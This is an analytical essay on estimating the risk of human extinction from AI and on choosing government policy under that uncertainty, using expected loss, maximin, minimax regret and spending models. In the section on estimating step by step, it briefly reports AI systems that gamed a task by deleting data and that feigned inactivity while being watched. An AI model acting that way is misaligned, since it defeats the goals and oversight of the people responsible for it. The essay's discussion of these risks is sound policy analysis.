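Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. In their example, forecasters F and G predict separate events, so luck affects each score separately. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out when their scores were compared. On the same assumptions, about 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score, or about a thousand if every question had a true probability below 1%. Someone with enough time could perhaps run such a test on rare storms or bankruptcies. But nobody could find a thousand events that resemble human extinction, so their conclusion still holds for extinction.

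### Why the estimates may be too high

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are biased upwards. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and they then work among others who share that belief. Within the AI safety community, people can show commitment to the cause by stating a high p(doom). Forecasting attracts people from effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly treated AI as an existential threat.

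Probability estimates can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending an event on the subject at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% before it began. AI researchers gave a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question in 2023. Self-selection probably explains much of the difference, though the organisers changed the wording slightly and asked more than two years later.

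Scoring rules also push estimates upward. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who says 0% receives an infinite penalty if the event happens, while one who says 1% instead of one in a million loses almost nothing if it doesn't. Someone with only a vague range in mind therefore has good reason to report the upper end.

Forecasters may also copy one another. The organisers of the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the published medians to become anchors in future tournaments, so forecasts could converge without any new evidence. Something similar seems to have happened with AI models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, and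 the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers in 2023. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys or experts. An adviser therefore probably cannot use a chatbot's answer as an independent check on the survey figure.

These are good reasons to distrust the averages, but they don't show how far the minister should lower them, and some considerations suggest the averages are too low. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters might also have reasons to underestimate, but they leave those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That principle about government has no bearing on the size of p. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. This could be because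 learning about the subject makes people worry, or because worried people choose to study it.

### Estimating step by step

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. He agrees that extinction from AI has no precedent but thinks its component steps have precedents. He would estimate the chances that someone builds AI more capable than people, that its goals conflict with human interests, and that it then wipes out a weaker species, and multiply the three.

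For the arrival of very capable AI, he points to chess, Go and exams, where machines already outperform most people, and to earlier breakthroughs in design. For conflicting goals, he cites a system that learned to sort data by deleting it and another that pretended to be inactive while researchers were watching. For extinction, he cites the animals that invasive species have wiped out. He also notes that the extinction rate has risen to between 100 and 1,000 times its earlier level since humans came to dominate the planet.

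Splitting the estimate into steps can help people find where they disagree most. Suppose a relaxed adviser gives the three steps 50%, 20% and 1%, for a total of 0.1%, and a worried adviser gives them 90%, 50% and 20%, for a total of 9%. Their totals differ by a factor of 90, but most of the gap comes from the last step, where they differ by a factor of 20. They could spend their time on whether a hostile system could kill everyone rather than on how fast AI is improving.

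The last step has the weakest precedents. Narayanan and Kapoor reject animal extinctions as a guide, and Vermeer's work at RAND gives another reason for caution, since people are unusually numerous and widely spread. The product also covers only one of the routes in the minister's template. Tokson's method therefore explains p in a way that others can examine, which partly meets the demand for justification, but it does not make p reliable.

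Tokson's other reply does not depend on the method. Governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently, although he accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater. He thinks a government might reasonably decide that AI's benefits outweigh its dangers, but he objects to treating uncertainty as a reason to do nothing.

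He is right that an unreliable estimate isn't evidence that the risk is small. Suppose the minister is 90% sure that the forecasters have no insight, in which case she would put the risk at one in a million. She sees a 10% chance that the AI experts' median of 3% is right. Her estimate is then about 0.3%, more than four times the level at which extinction contributes as much to the expected loss as survivable disasters do. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that she has made up the 10% as well, and they compare this way of reasoning to Pascal's wager. But to reach a figure low enough to ignore, she would have to be about 98% sure that the forecasters have no insight, which is itself a confident claim.

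Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader commenting under their essay similarly argues that if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies raise it.

### Writing disasters and pricing them separately

*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to improve the estimates. One group of people invents disasters in detail, and a different group estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. The method is meant partly to counter what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst thing on record is the worst that can happen.

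The model for this is an exercise that the US government already sets for insurers. In one version, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and some radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The wind carries the caesium about ten kilometres north-east. Insurers have to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers. No such attack has ever happened, but the details allow insurers to calculate what they would lose.

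For AI, the procedure would go as follows:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of an AI disaster.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates its probability and the losses if it happened.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates in light of real events.
4. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the estimate, then writes another story.

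In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to find a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials in a laboratory, and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. An underwriter can question each step, such as whether the laboratory would notice.

The paper's mathematical model sorts events into those that have happened, those people have imagined and those nobody has yet imagined. Each new story moves an event from the unimagined group to the imagined one. Losses build up through occasional sudden jumps, and each type of jump has its own frequency and average size. A jump of $1 trillion once every fifty years, for example, would cost an average of $20 billion a year. An analyst who looks only at the historical record leaves out every type of jump that has not yet occurred. If the paper's assumptions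 about the costs of writing and assessing stories hold, its procedure gives more complete and better calibrated estimates than history alone.

According to the model, it also helps to keep the writers and the underwriters independent, study several kinds of risk at once, and include causes and possible countermeasures in the stories. The procedure can reduce fear as well as raise it, because a frightening story may turn out to need so many unlikely steps that the underwriters give it a tiny probability.

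These results come from a model and depend on its assumptions, including that people record every imagined event in full and never forget it. The Atlanta exercise is only a partial precedent, because insurers in it mainly estimate losses, not the probability of the attack. The method is least suited to extinction, where the losses are easy to state, the only hard part is estimating the probability, and underwriters could never correct their estimates after the event. The minister could best use the method to replace the assumed 20% chance of a survivable disaster with a better-founded estimate.

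### Using a range

The minister still has to fill in the column for p. She should give a range, because a single figure would hide the disagreement from her table's readers. Before she compares the estimates, she should convert them to the same event and period.

Suppose her planning period is ten years. Hubinger's figure already fits that period. The 2022 tournament covered about 78 years. If the risk were the same every year, the AI experts' median of 3% would come to about 0.4% per decade, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 0.05%. But the risk is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If it is concentrated in the years when AI first surpasses people, and those years fall within the next ten, nearly all of the experts' 3% falls within her planning period. Irving's 50% has no deadline, so she cannot convert it to a ten-year figure.

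Definitions also need checking. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, surveyed in late 2025, gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The survivable disaster in the invented country costs twenty times that much, so these answers are of little use for estimating p.

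She should also ask what each forecaster assumed about policy. One of Hanania's readers suggests that some low estimates assume governments will restrict AI. Such a forecast may be sensible, but it is too low for the minister's "no action" row, which should show the risk without new measures. Williams's 70% does assume no new measures, but it covers only three years.

After these conversions, she might end up with a range from 0.05% to 10%. The true probability could fall outside it, since the forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction. The range is so wide that it is nearly useless for setting an exact budget, but it can still help her choose among three options, because for that she only needs to know where in the range her choice would change.

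If she goes by expected loss, the partial hedge is better than no action at every value of p, because it costs $0.1 trillion and saves $0.2 trillion, half of the expected loss from survivable disasters. Restriction costs $2.9 trillion more than the hedge and halves p, which is worth $300 trillion times p. Restriction is therefore the better choice if p is above about 0.97%, and the hedge is better if p is lower. The advisers don't need to settle whether p is 2% or 10%, because restriction is better at either value.

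The AI experts' estimate of 3% by 2100 falls below that threshold if the risk is spread evenly over the century, and above it if the risk is concentrated in the next ten years. The threshold is also at the level of G's floor, where no forecaster's record could show whether "1%" means one in a hundred or one in a million. It also depends on the assumed effect of the policy. If restriction cut p by only a tenth, p would have to be nearly 5% before restriction was worth its extra cost.

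People who agree on the probability of extinction could still disagree about how fast AI should be developed. In the December 2024 survey, half of the researchers put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts asked what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than at present and 34% chose slower. Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems.

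## Choose a decision rule

The minister has so far compared her options by expected loss, which made restriction the better choice if p was above about 0.97%. Some people distrust this rule because it depends on guesses about p. Others think a government facing extinction should start with the worst case. The rules they prefer can lead to different choices from the same figures.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes the problem that all of these rules address. A decision maker has a list of options and a list of "states", the ways the world might be, and doesn't know which state is true. The rules therefore deal with "known unknowns" and don't help with a disaster that nobody has imagined. The minister's main unknown is p, and she assumes for now that the hedge doesn't change it.

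### Expected loss

Under the first rule, she chooses the option with the lowest expected loss. In trillions of dollars, the expected losses are:

- No action: 0.4 + 600p
- Partial hedge: 0.3 + 600p
- Restriction: 3.2 + 300p

The 0.3 for the hedge is the 0.1 she gives up to adopt it plus the 0.2 she still expects to lose in survivable disasters. The 3.2 for restriction is the 3 she gives up to adopt it plus the same 0.2.

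The hedge is better than no action at every value of p, so decision theorists would say that it "dominates" no action. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports a consensus among them that decisions should respect dominance. But the hedge's advantage depends on the assumed 20% chance of a survivable disaster. The hedge costs $0.1 trillion and saves $1 trillion if the disaster happens, so it is worth buying only if that chance is above 10%.

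The harder choice is between the hedge and restriction, because neither dominates the other. Restriction has to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.48 percentage points, or roughly one in 200, to be worth its extra $2.9 trillion. The threshold for p is therefore 0.97% if restriction halves p, and about 4.8% if it cuts p by a tenth. Two advisers who disagree about p and about how well restriction works could still recommend the same option if they agree on how many percentage points it takes off the risk.

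Minimizing expected loss suits governments because they make thousands of decisions. If a government's probabilities are right, it will probably lose less in the long run by following this rule than by following another. This argument is weaker for extinction, because no later decisions could offset the loss. The rule still accounts for how likely and how bad each outcome is, and it lets the minister compare reducing the risk of extinction with other uses of the money.

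Phillips-Robins (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* that US agencies should use benefit-cost analysis even for risks of extinction. This is close to expected loss, but also counts what a policy gains. He accepts that the numbers become unreliable when a quantity has a "fat tail", meaning extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Height has a thin tail, with nobody on record reaching nine feet, but share prices have a fat one. The S&P 500's worst monthly fall between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4%, compared with around 15% on a bell curve with the same average and spread.

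The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much the probability of extreme outcomes could matter for climate change. Scientists put the chance that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by more than five degrees at about 5%. If the probability of greater warming falls quickly (a thin tail), there is little chance of more than six degrees, but if it falls slowly (a fat tail), the chance of more than ten degrees is above 1%. Under certain assumptions, a fat tail makes the expected loss infinite, and society should spend nearly all its income on avoiding that loss.

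Phillips-Robins replies that the loss cannot be infinite, because nothing worse than extinction can happen, and people accept some risk of death in exchange for other things. But once an analyst caps the loss, the answer depends heavily on the cap. If the minister valued extinction at $1,200 trillion instead of $600 trillion, her threshold would fall from 0.97% to 0.48%. Phillips-Robins therefore wants officials to start with the calculation, then support its result with a plausible argument in words.

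### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires no probabilities, so it appeals to anyone who thinks the estimates of p are worthless.

In the invented country, extinction is the worst outcome under all three options, since even restriction only halves its chance. If extinction happens, the total loss is $600 trillion with no action, $600.1 trillion with the hedge and $603 trillion with restriction. A minister who followed maximin literally would therefore choose no action, which has the smallest worst-case loss, even though people usually think of maximin as a very cautious rule.

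The result also depends on the assumption that the survivable disaster and extinction cannot both happen. If they could, the worst totals would be $602 trillion, $601.1 trillion and $604 trillion, and the minister would buy the hedge. Her choice would then depend on the damage from the smaller disaster, even though she had adopted the rule out of concern about extinction.

Phillips-Robins makes a similar complaint about pandemics. Many policies would make one less likely, but none can rule it out, so asking which policy removes the worst case doesn't help an official choose. Where a policy can remove the worst case, he thinks maximin is too strict. He imagines a heart drug that will probably save thousands of lives over ten years but has a 0.001% chance of a serious long-term danger that the trials missed. Under maximin, the regulator has to reject it. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated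 Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine climate and the economy, also calls maximin decisions "often too conservative".

A looser version of the rule avoids the literal version's odd result. The minister judges each option at the worst value of p that she considers plausible, and chooses the one with the lowest expected loss at that value. Suppose she extends her range down to 0.01%, in case every forecaster is too pessimistic, and leaves the top at 10%. The worst value is still 10%, where the expected losses are $60.4 trillion for no action, $60.3 trillion for the hedge and $33.2 trillion for restriction, so she would choose restriction.

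Tokson uses maximin in roughly this sense to argue for regulating AI. He thinks the rule is appropriate when a new technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe and nobody can measure its costs and benefits. If regulation would meaningfully reduce the catastrophic risk, he prefers it to waiting for better measurements. In 2024 he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced AI models. The governor vetoed it later that year.

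Tokson's argument is a good reply to people who treat uncertainty as a reason to wait, because waiting also exposes the public to a risk that nobody has measured. But "nontrivial" is a judgement about probability. If the top of the minister's range were 0.9% instead of 10%, she would choose the hedge under the same rule. Phillips-Robins objects that anyone who applies a precautionary rule only above some level of plausibility needs numbers to set that level, and might as well use them in a benefit-cost analysis.

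Judging everything at the worst p can also justify almost any expense. With a top value of 10%, the minister would accept restriction costing up to about $30 trillion, which is five years of the country's GDP. She would accept this even if she thought p was probably near the bottom of the range. Tokson can support basic safety requirements without going this far, because cheap requirements could be worth having under expected loss too.

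### When the worst case should decide

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, thinks officials should rarely use maximin. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls it in general "a terrible idea" for regulation, because it is likely to make people worse off overall. He then gives four situations in which it is attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. They are highly improbable, but so bad that preventing them may still be worth the cost.
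3. The distribution has a fat tail, so that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may support the same policy as maximin, so an official doesn't need a special rule. Maximin could change the choice of policy in the third and fourth, and extinction from AI arguably belongs in the fourth. Even there, Sunstein sees a difficulty with maximin if removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up very large gains.

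The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, also limited it to special cases. He thought it made most sense when people could not rely on probabilities, cared little about gains above a safe minimum, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. AI may meet the first condition and certainly meets the third. It is much harder to argue that people care little about the gains, which might include cures for diseases that kill them now.

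Sunstein uses the word "miracles" for extraordinarily high payoffs that have a low or unknown probability. An official who bases a policy on an unlikely catastrophe has to explain why an equally unlikely miracle should be given no weight.

Forgone benefits could change the minister's choice. Suppose the $3 trillion price of restriction leaves them out, AI has a 10% chance of bringing the country benefits worth $60 trillion (ten years of GDP), and restriction would halve that chance. Including the forgone benefits adds $3 trillion to restriction's expected cost, so p would have to be nearly 2% before restriction was better than the hedge. Supporters of restriction can reply that a country that survives may still get the benefits later. That is a reason to count a delay as a smaller loss than never getting them, but the benefits would still come too late for people who die waiting for a cure.

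### Minimax regret

Another rule, minimax regret, accounts for both possible mistakes: restricting AI when the danger was small and failing to restrict it when the danger was large. For each value of p, the minister works out each option's "regret", which is how much worse it does than the best option at that value. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maximin, but the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

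The table below gives the figures, in trillions of dollars, for a range from 0.01% to 10%. It shows only the two ends of the range because the largest regret always falls at one of them.

| Option | Expected loss at p = 0.01% | Expected loss at p = 10% | Regret at 0.01% | Regret at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.46 | 60.4 | 0.10 | 27.2 |
| Partial hedge | 0.36 | 60.3 | 0 | 27.1 |
| Restriction | 3.23 | 33.2 | 2.87 | 0 |

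Restriction has the smallest maximum regret. If the minister restricts AI and the danger was tiny, she has wasted $2.87 trillion, nearly half a year's GDP. If she buys only the hedge and p was 10%, her mistake costs $27.1 trillion.

The result depends on the ends of the range, so minimax regret doesn't let the minister avoid judging how likely extinction is. If the top of the range were below about 1.9%, the hedge would have the smaller maximum regret. For these two options, minimax regret always gives the same answer as expected loss at the midpoint of the range. With a range from 0.01% to 10%, the minister is acting as though p were about 5%, a figure she may never have believed and most of the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament would have rejected.

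The minister could try to avoid choosing a range by ignoring probabilities and applying minimax regret directly to outcomes. In a future where restriction would have prevented extinction, the hedge would leave her with a loss of $600.1 trillion, when restriction would have limited it to $3 trillion. Her regret from restriction could never exceed its $3 trillion cost, so she would choose restriction however small p was, as long as it was above zero. Literal maximin led to no action, so a government that ignores probabilities can get opposite answers from two respectable rules.

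Unlike judging every option at the worst p, minimax regret makes the minister count the cost of excessive caution. Its weakness is that the result depends on the extreme values of both p and costs, which are the figures people know least about. If she thought restriction might cost as much as $30 trillion, including forgone benefits, its largest regret would be about $29.9 trillion, and the hedge would be the better choice under this rule.

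### Can anyone decide without a probability?

Phillips-Robins makes the more ambitious claim that deep uncertainty is an incoherent idea in practical policymaking. He draws on the economist Milton Friedman, who thought we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, whatever they say about it. Someone who takes the New York subway to work must think the chance of a terrorist attack on it that day is very small, even if she insists that nobody can put a number on it. A person at a road crossing must either walk or wait. Similarly, a minister who does nothing about AI is betting that action would do more harm than good.

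A related argument is about consistency. Suppose an adviser pays $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if an AI bill passes, and another $60 for a ticket that returns $100 if it fails. He has spent $120 and will get back $100 whether or not the bill passes. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book". People can avoid one by making sure their betting prices follow the laws of probability, and defenders of the argument conclude that a rational person must have a probability for everything.

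The main reply comes from the theory of imprecise probabilities, which allows a rational person to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If the adviser thinks the bill's chance of passing is somewhere between 30% and 60%, he could pay up to $30 for the first ticket and up to $40 for the second. He would pay at most $70 for the pair, so his prices are consistent and nobody could make a Dutch book against him, even though he hasn't settled on one probability.

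Phillips-Robins acknowledges that critics find it far-fetched to expect people to take one side of every bet. He answers that officials have to make policy even if they can refuse bets. This is true, but an observer can infer too little from their choices to support his argument. If the minister chooses the hedge over restriction, the observer can infer only that she is acting as though p were below 0.97%, which could mean 0.9% or one in a billion.

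Phillips-Robins also considers an example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist, if pressed, could name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on it. Phillips-Robins replies that officials should improve poor estimates instead of abandoning them, and that rules of thumb such as maximin are open to the same human biases. Better estimates would help, but officials may have to act on the risk of extinction before anyone knows how to make them.

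Using a range of probabilities causes problems too. Suppose someone offers the adviser a bet that wins $15 if an event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet with the payoffs reversed. If he thinks the event's probability is anywhere between 10% and 90%, he could reasonably refuse each bet on its own. Yet taking both would guarantee him $5. He can avoid refusing both by considering them together, but a government rarely sees all its bets at once.

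So deep uncertainty is a coherent idea, and the minister can honestly say that she has no single value for p. But to choose sensibly, she still has to make some judgement about probability. Under the worst-p rule she has to defend the top of her range, and under minimax regret she has to defend both ends.

### Pascal's mugging and cutoffs

Blaise Pascal argued that a sensible person should bet on the existence of God. An infinite reward multiplied by any chance above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs any finite loss from believing. Narayanan and Kapoor had this wager in mind when they objected to basing AI policy on small probabilities of extinction.

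Pascal's mugging is a version with finite numbers. An unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a billion lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if you give him some fixed chance of telling the truth, he can keep raising the number of lives until the expected value favours paying him. Policy can face the same problem. Some scientists once suggested that a particle accelerator had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", an object that could collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere. Phillips-Robins describes the worry that if extinction is bad enough, merely suggesting such a possibility would be enough to stop the research.

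One proposal is to ignore any probability below a cutoff, such as one in a million. People already treat some risks this way, such as the risk of being hit by a meteorite. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances. But he proposes that agencies should not ignore a risk just because it falls below an arbitrary threshold.

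The first problem with cutoffs is that a risk can fall below the cutoff simply because of how someone divides it up. A 0.1% chance of extinction over ten years is about one in 3.7 million on any given day. With a cutoff of one in a million, the minister could ignore the risk every day for ten years, although she would have to take it seriously over the whole period. She could make the same mistake by splitting extinction into a thousand separate routes and dismissing each of them.

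The right cutoff also seems to depend on what is at stake. Phillips-Robins suggests that a 0.01% risk of an accident at a nuclear power station might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. Officials who set the cutoff for each danger according to how bad it is are again weighing probability against damage.

Third, any cutoff forces an odd choice somewhere. Saving a million lives with a probability of 0.99999 seems better than saving one life for certain. Accepting another slight fall in probability to save vastly more lives also seems better, and the same is true at each further step. After about two million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion. Anyone who rejects the final gamble has to say which step was a mistake, but no step looks much worse than the one before it. Philosophers call accepting the whole series "fanaticism".

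Phillips-Robins's more practical answer is to become more sceptical as claims get larger. Modest evidence is enough to believe that a policy will save ten lives, but an analysis that finds it will save billions is probably mistaken. On some models of learning from evidence, the probability falls so quickly as the promised benefit grows that a bigger promise has a lower expected value. For AI, the number of lives at stake is the population, so the minister has no reason to doubt it. She should direct this scepticism at the claim that restriction would halve p. If she found it more believable that restriction would cut p by a tenth, her threshold would rise to 4.8%.

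A 1% chance of extinction is too large to raise these puzzles. Governments routinely act on such chances. For example, US rules require many homeowners to insure against a flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year. Even counting only people alive now, a 1% chance of extinction in the invented country is an expected loss of $6 trillion, a full year of GDP.

At one in a billion, by contrast, the expected loss from extinction is $600,000. Halving the risk would justify spending $2.9 trillion only if the minister valued the loss at nearly ten million times her present figure, perhaps by including everyone who might live in the distant future. Her policy would then depend on a huge number multiplied by a tiny one, with little evidence for either. A small probability does not always make a decision Pascalian, however. Aviation regulators expect failures that would destroy an airliner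 to occur about once in a billion hours of flight, and engineers can support those figures with tests of parts and records of many flights.

The minister's main difficulty is that somebody who says 1% may only mean "very unlikely", like the forecaster who never gave a figure below 1%. She should not dismiss a 1% risk as Pascalian, but she needs some reason to think the true figure isn't thousands of times smaller.

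### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing policies that do acceptably in most of the futures people can foresee. Analysts usually begin with a forecast and look for the best response to it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, recommend starting with a plan and looking for the futures in which it fails. Their method has four steps:

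1. The people making the decision agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test each option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate success from failure.
4. They compare the options' strengths and weaknesses, and return to the first step if they need better ones.

A study of climate policy shows what this involves. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (Rennels, Errickson and colleagues, 2026) examines how quickly the world should cut carbon dioxide emissions when economists disagree about which model to use. The study built 100 models by combining published versions of four disputed parts: population and economic growth, the climate's response, the cost of cutting emissions, and the damage from warming.

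They then calculated the best policy under each of the 100 models and tested every policy in every model. Each time, they measured regret, which is the gap between the policy's result and the best possible result if that model were true. The policy with the smallest maximum regret eliminated net emissions by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than a policy based on giving every model equal weight.

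Rennels and colleagues found that this result arose because emitting too much carbon was a much worse mistake than emitting too little. Emitting about 500 billion tonnes too much led to an average regret about four times as high, and a maximum regret about fifteen times as high, as emitting the same amount too little. The worst results came mainly from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Minimising average regret instead of maximum regret also led to a 2050 date, so the finding does not depend only on the worst case.

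The minister faces a similar imbalance, since buying only the hedge could be a much more expensive mistake than restricting AI. But an analysis that varies the danger widely and the cost of preventing it only slightly tends to favour precaution. Rennels and colleagues say they had few alternative models for the cost of cutting emissions, so they explored that cost less thoroughly than the damage from warming. The example of the invented country has the same fault, because p varies by a factor of a thousand while restriction always costs $3 trillion.

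The policies in the climate study also do not change as people learn more. An earlier application from California shows how much revision can help. RAND tested a water agency's 2005 plan, which did not consider climate change, in 200 possible futures. The plan ran well over budget in about 120 of them. Analysts found that it did poorly only if three things happened together: less rain, less of that rain reaching underground stores, and larger than expected effects on imported water.

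The agency could reduce the number of expensive futures to about 30 by checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. It chose this approach and added some recycling and storage, which brought the number down to 25. According to Lempert and colleagues, even residents who doubted climate change supported the plan, without having to agree on a forecast first.

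Two recent works recommend a similar approach for AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) advises planners to spend less time debating precise probabilities and more on scenarios that are plausible, serious and difficult, especially those for which nobody has prepared. It adds that plans for harder scenarios often work in easier ones. Plans for easier scenarios are less likely to work in harder ones. For example, offline hospital records would be useful in many disasters but would not stop an AI system that could kill everyone. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests choosing preparations that are valuable in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the most severe ones. The partial hedge is valuable in many futures, but it does not protect against extinction so long as it leaves p unchanged.

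The method could help the minister by prompting her to look for better options. Suppose she adds targeted limits on AI to the hedge for another $0.3 trillion, and they cut p by a tenth. The expected loss would be 0.6 + 540p, which is lower than for any of the original options if p is between 0.5% and about 1.1%. The limits are therefore a useful addition for someone who thinks p is close to 1%. At p = 10%, however, the expected loss would be $21.4 trillion higher than under restriction, so this compromise does not work across her whole range.

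Robust decision making has an important limit here because nobody has a good model of how AI would cause extinction, and running a poor model thousands of times does not improve it. Water engineers, by contrast, know roughly how rain fills a reservoir, and climate economists have decades of data to constrain their models. Analysts also have to decide which futures are plausible enough to include, which brings back the dispute about p. The method should be more dependable for survivable disasters, where the evidence is better.

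The minister can reasonably begin with expected loss and use minimax regret as a check when her range for p spans the threshold. With a range from 0.01% to 10%, minimax regret favours restriction by a wide margin if restriction halves p. If restriction cuts p by only a tenth, the largest regrets are almost equal, at $2.9 trillion for restriction and $3.1 trillion for the hedge. Evidence about how much restriction would reduce p could therefore matter as much to her decision as another survey about p.

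## Work out how much protection is worth buying

The minister's three options have fixed prices, but a real budget can be any size. To set one, she needs to know what a given cut in the risk is worth and what it would cost. Economists can roughly estimate its worth in money, but nobody has measured the cost, so every proposed budget is partly a guess.

### Covid-19 as a benchmark

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins with Covid-19, which killed 1.3 million Americans and had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. People cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid the disease, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP. If Americans gave up that much when facing a 0.3% risk, they might reasonably give up a similar amount to reduce a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large.

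Jones does not want to rely heavily on this comparison. The pandemic was fairly short, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to lose. He and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. People could also watch infections rise and fall and adjust their behaviour, whereas someone who spends money to prevent extinction gets no such feedback.

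### The price of a small risk

Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley explain in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that researchers estimate this figure by asking people what they would pay to lower their chance of dying this year by about 1 in 10,000. Researchers also infer it from behaviour, such as how much people spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they want for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 for that reduction in risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

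US agencies and Jones value a statistical life at around $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). Paying that much can make sense because it protects decades of remaining life and people can spread the payment over several years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, the payment works out at 5% to 10% of income a year. But that would be worth paying only to remove the whole risk.

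### Spending and risk in Jones's model

Jones therefore adds a model of what the spending achieves. Extinction can happen only once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in his baseline. If a country spends a total of n years' GDP on protection before then, the remaining risk is:

(1 − φ)δ + φδ(1 − ξ)ⁿ

Here δ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, and ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline sets δ at 1% and both φ and ξ at one half. Spending one year's GDP would then lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. No amount of spending could lower it below 0.5%.

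As spending on protection rises, each extra dollar brings less benefit, and giving it up is a greater sacrifice because people have less left to live on. The best budget is reached when the last dollar does as much good as it would have done if people had kept it. In the baseline, that budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones then changes one assumption at a time.

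| Assumption changed | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |
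| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5% |

Counting future people makes the biggest difference in the table. Every other row counts only people alive now, and the results in those rows depend mainly on how many percentage points of risk spending could ever remove. The baseline is half a point. If it were a quarter of a point, either because the risk was smaller or because less of it was removable, the best budget would fall to 8.3%. With Jones's other baseline values, the best budget is zero if spending could remove no more than about 0.12 points.

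The value of a life affects the result just as strongly, but officials know it to within a factor of two or three. The minister's range for p is 0.05% to 10%, a factor of 200, and she has no estimate of the removable share.

Jones's rule of thumb is to spend nothing if the product of three numbers is below 1, because even the first dollar would then do too little good. The numbers are the value of the removable risk in years of GDP (about 0.6 in the baseline), the number of years available (10) and the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5). Their product is 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget to zero.

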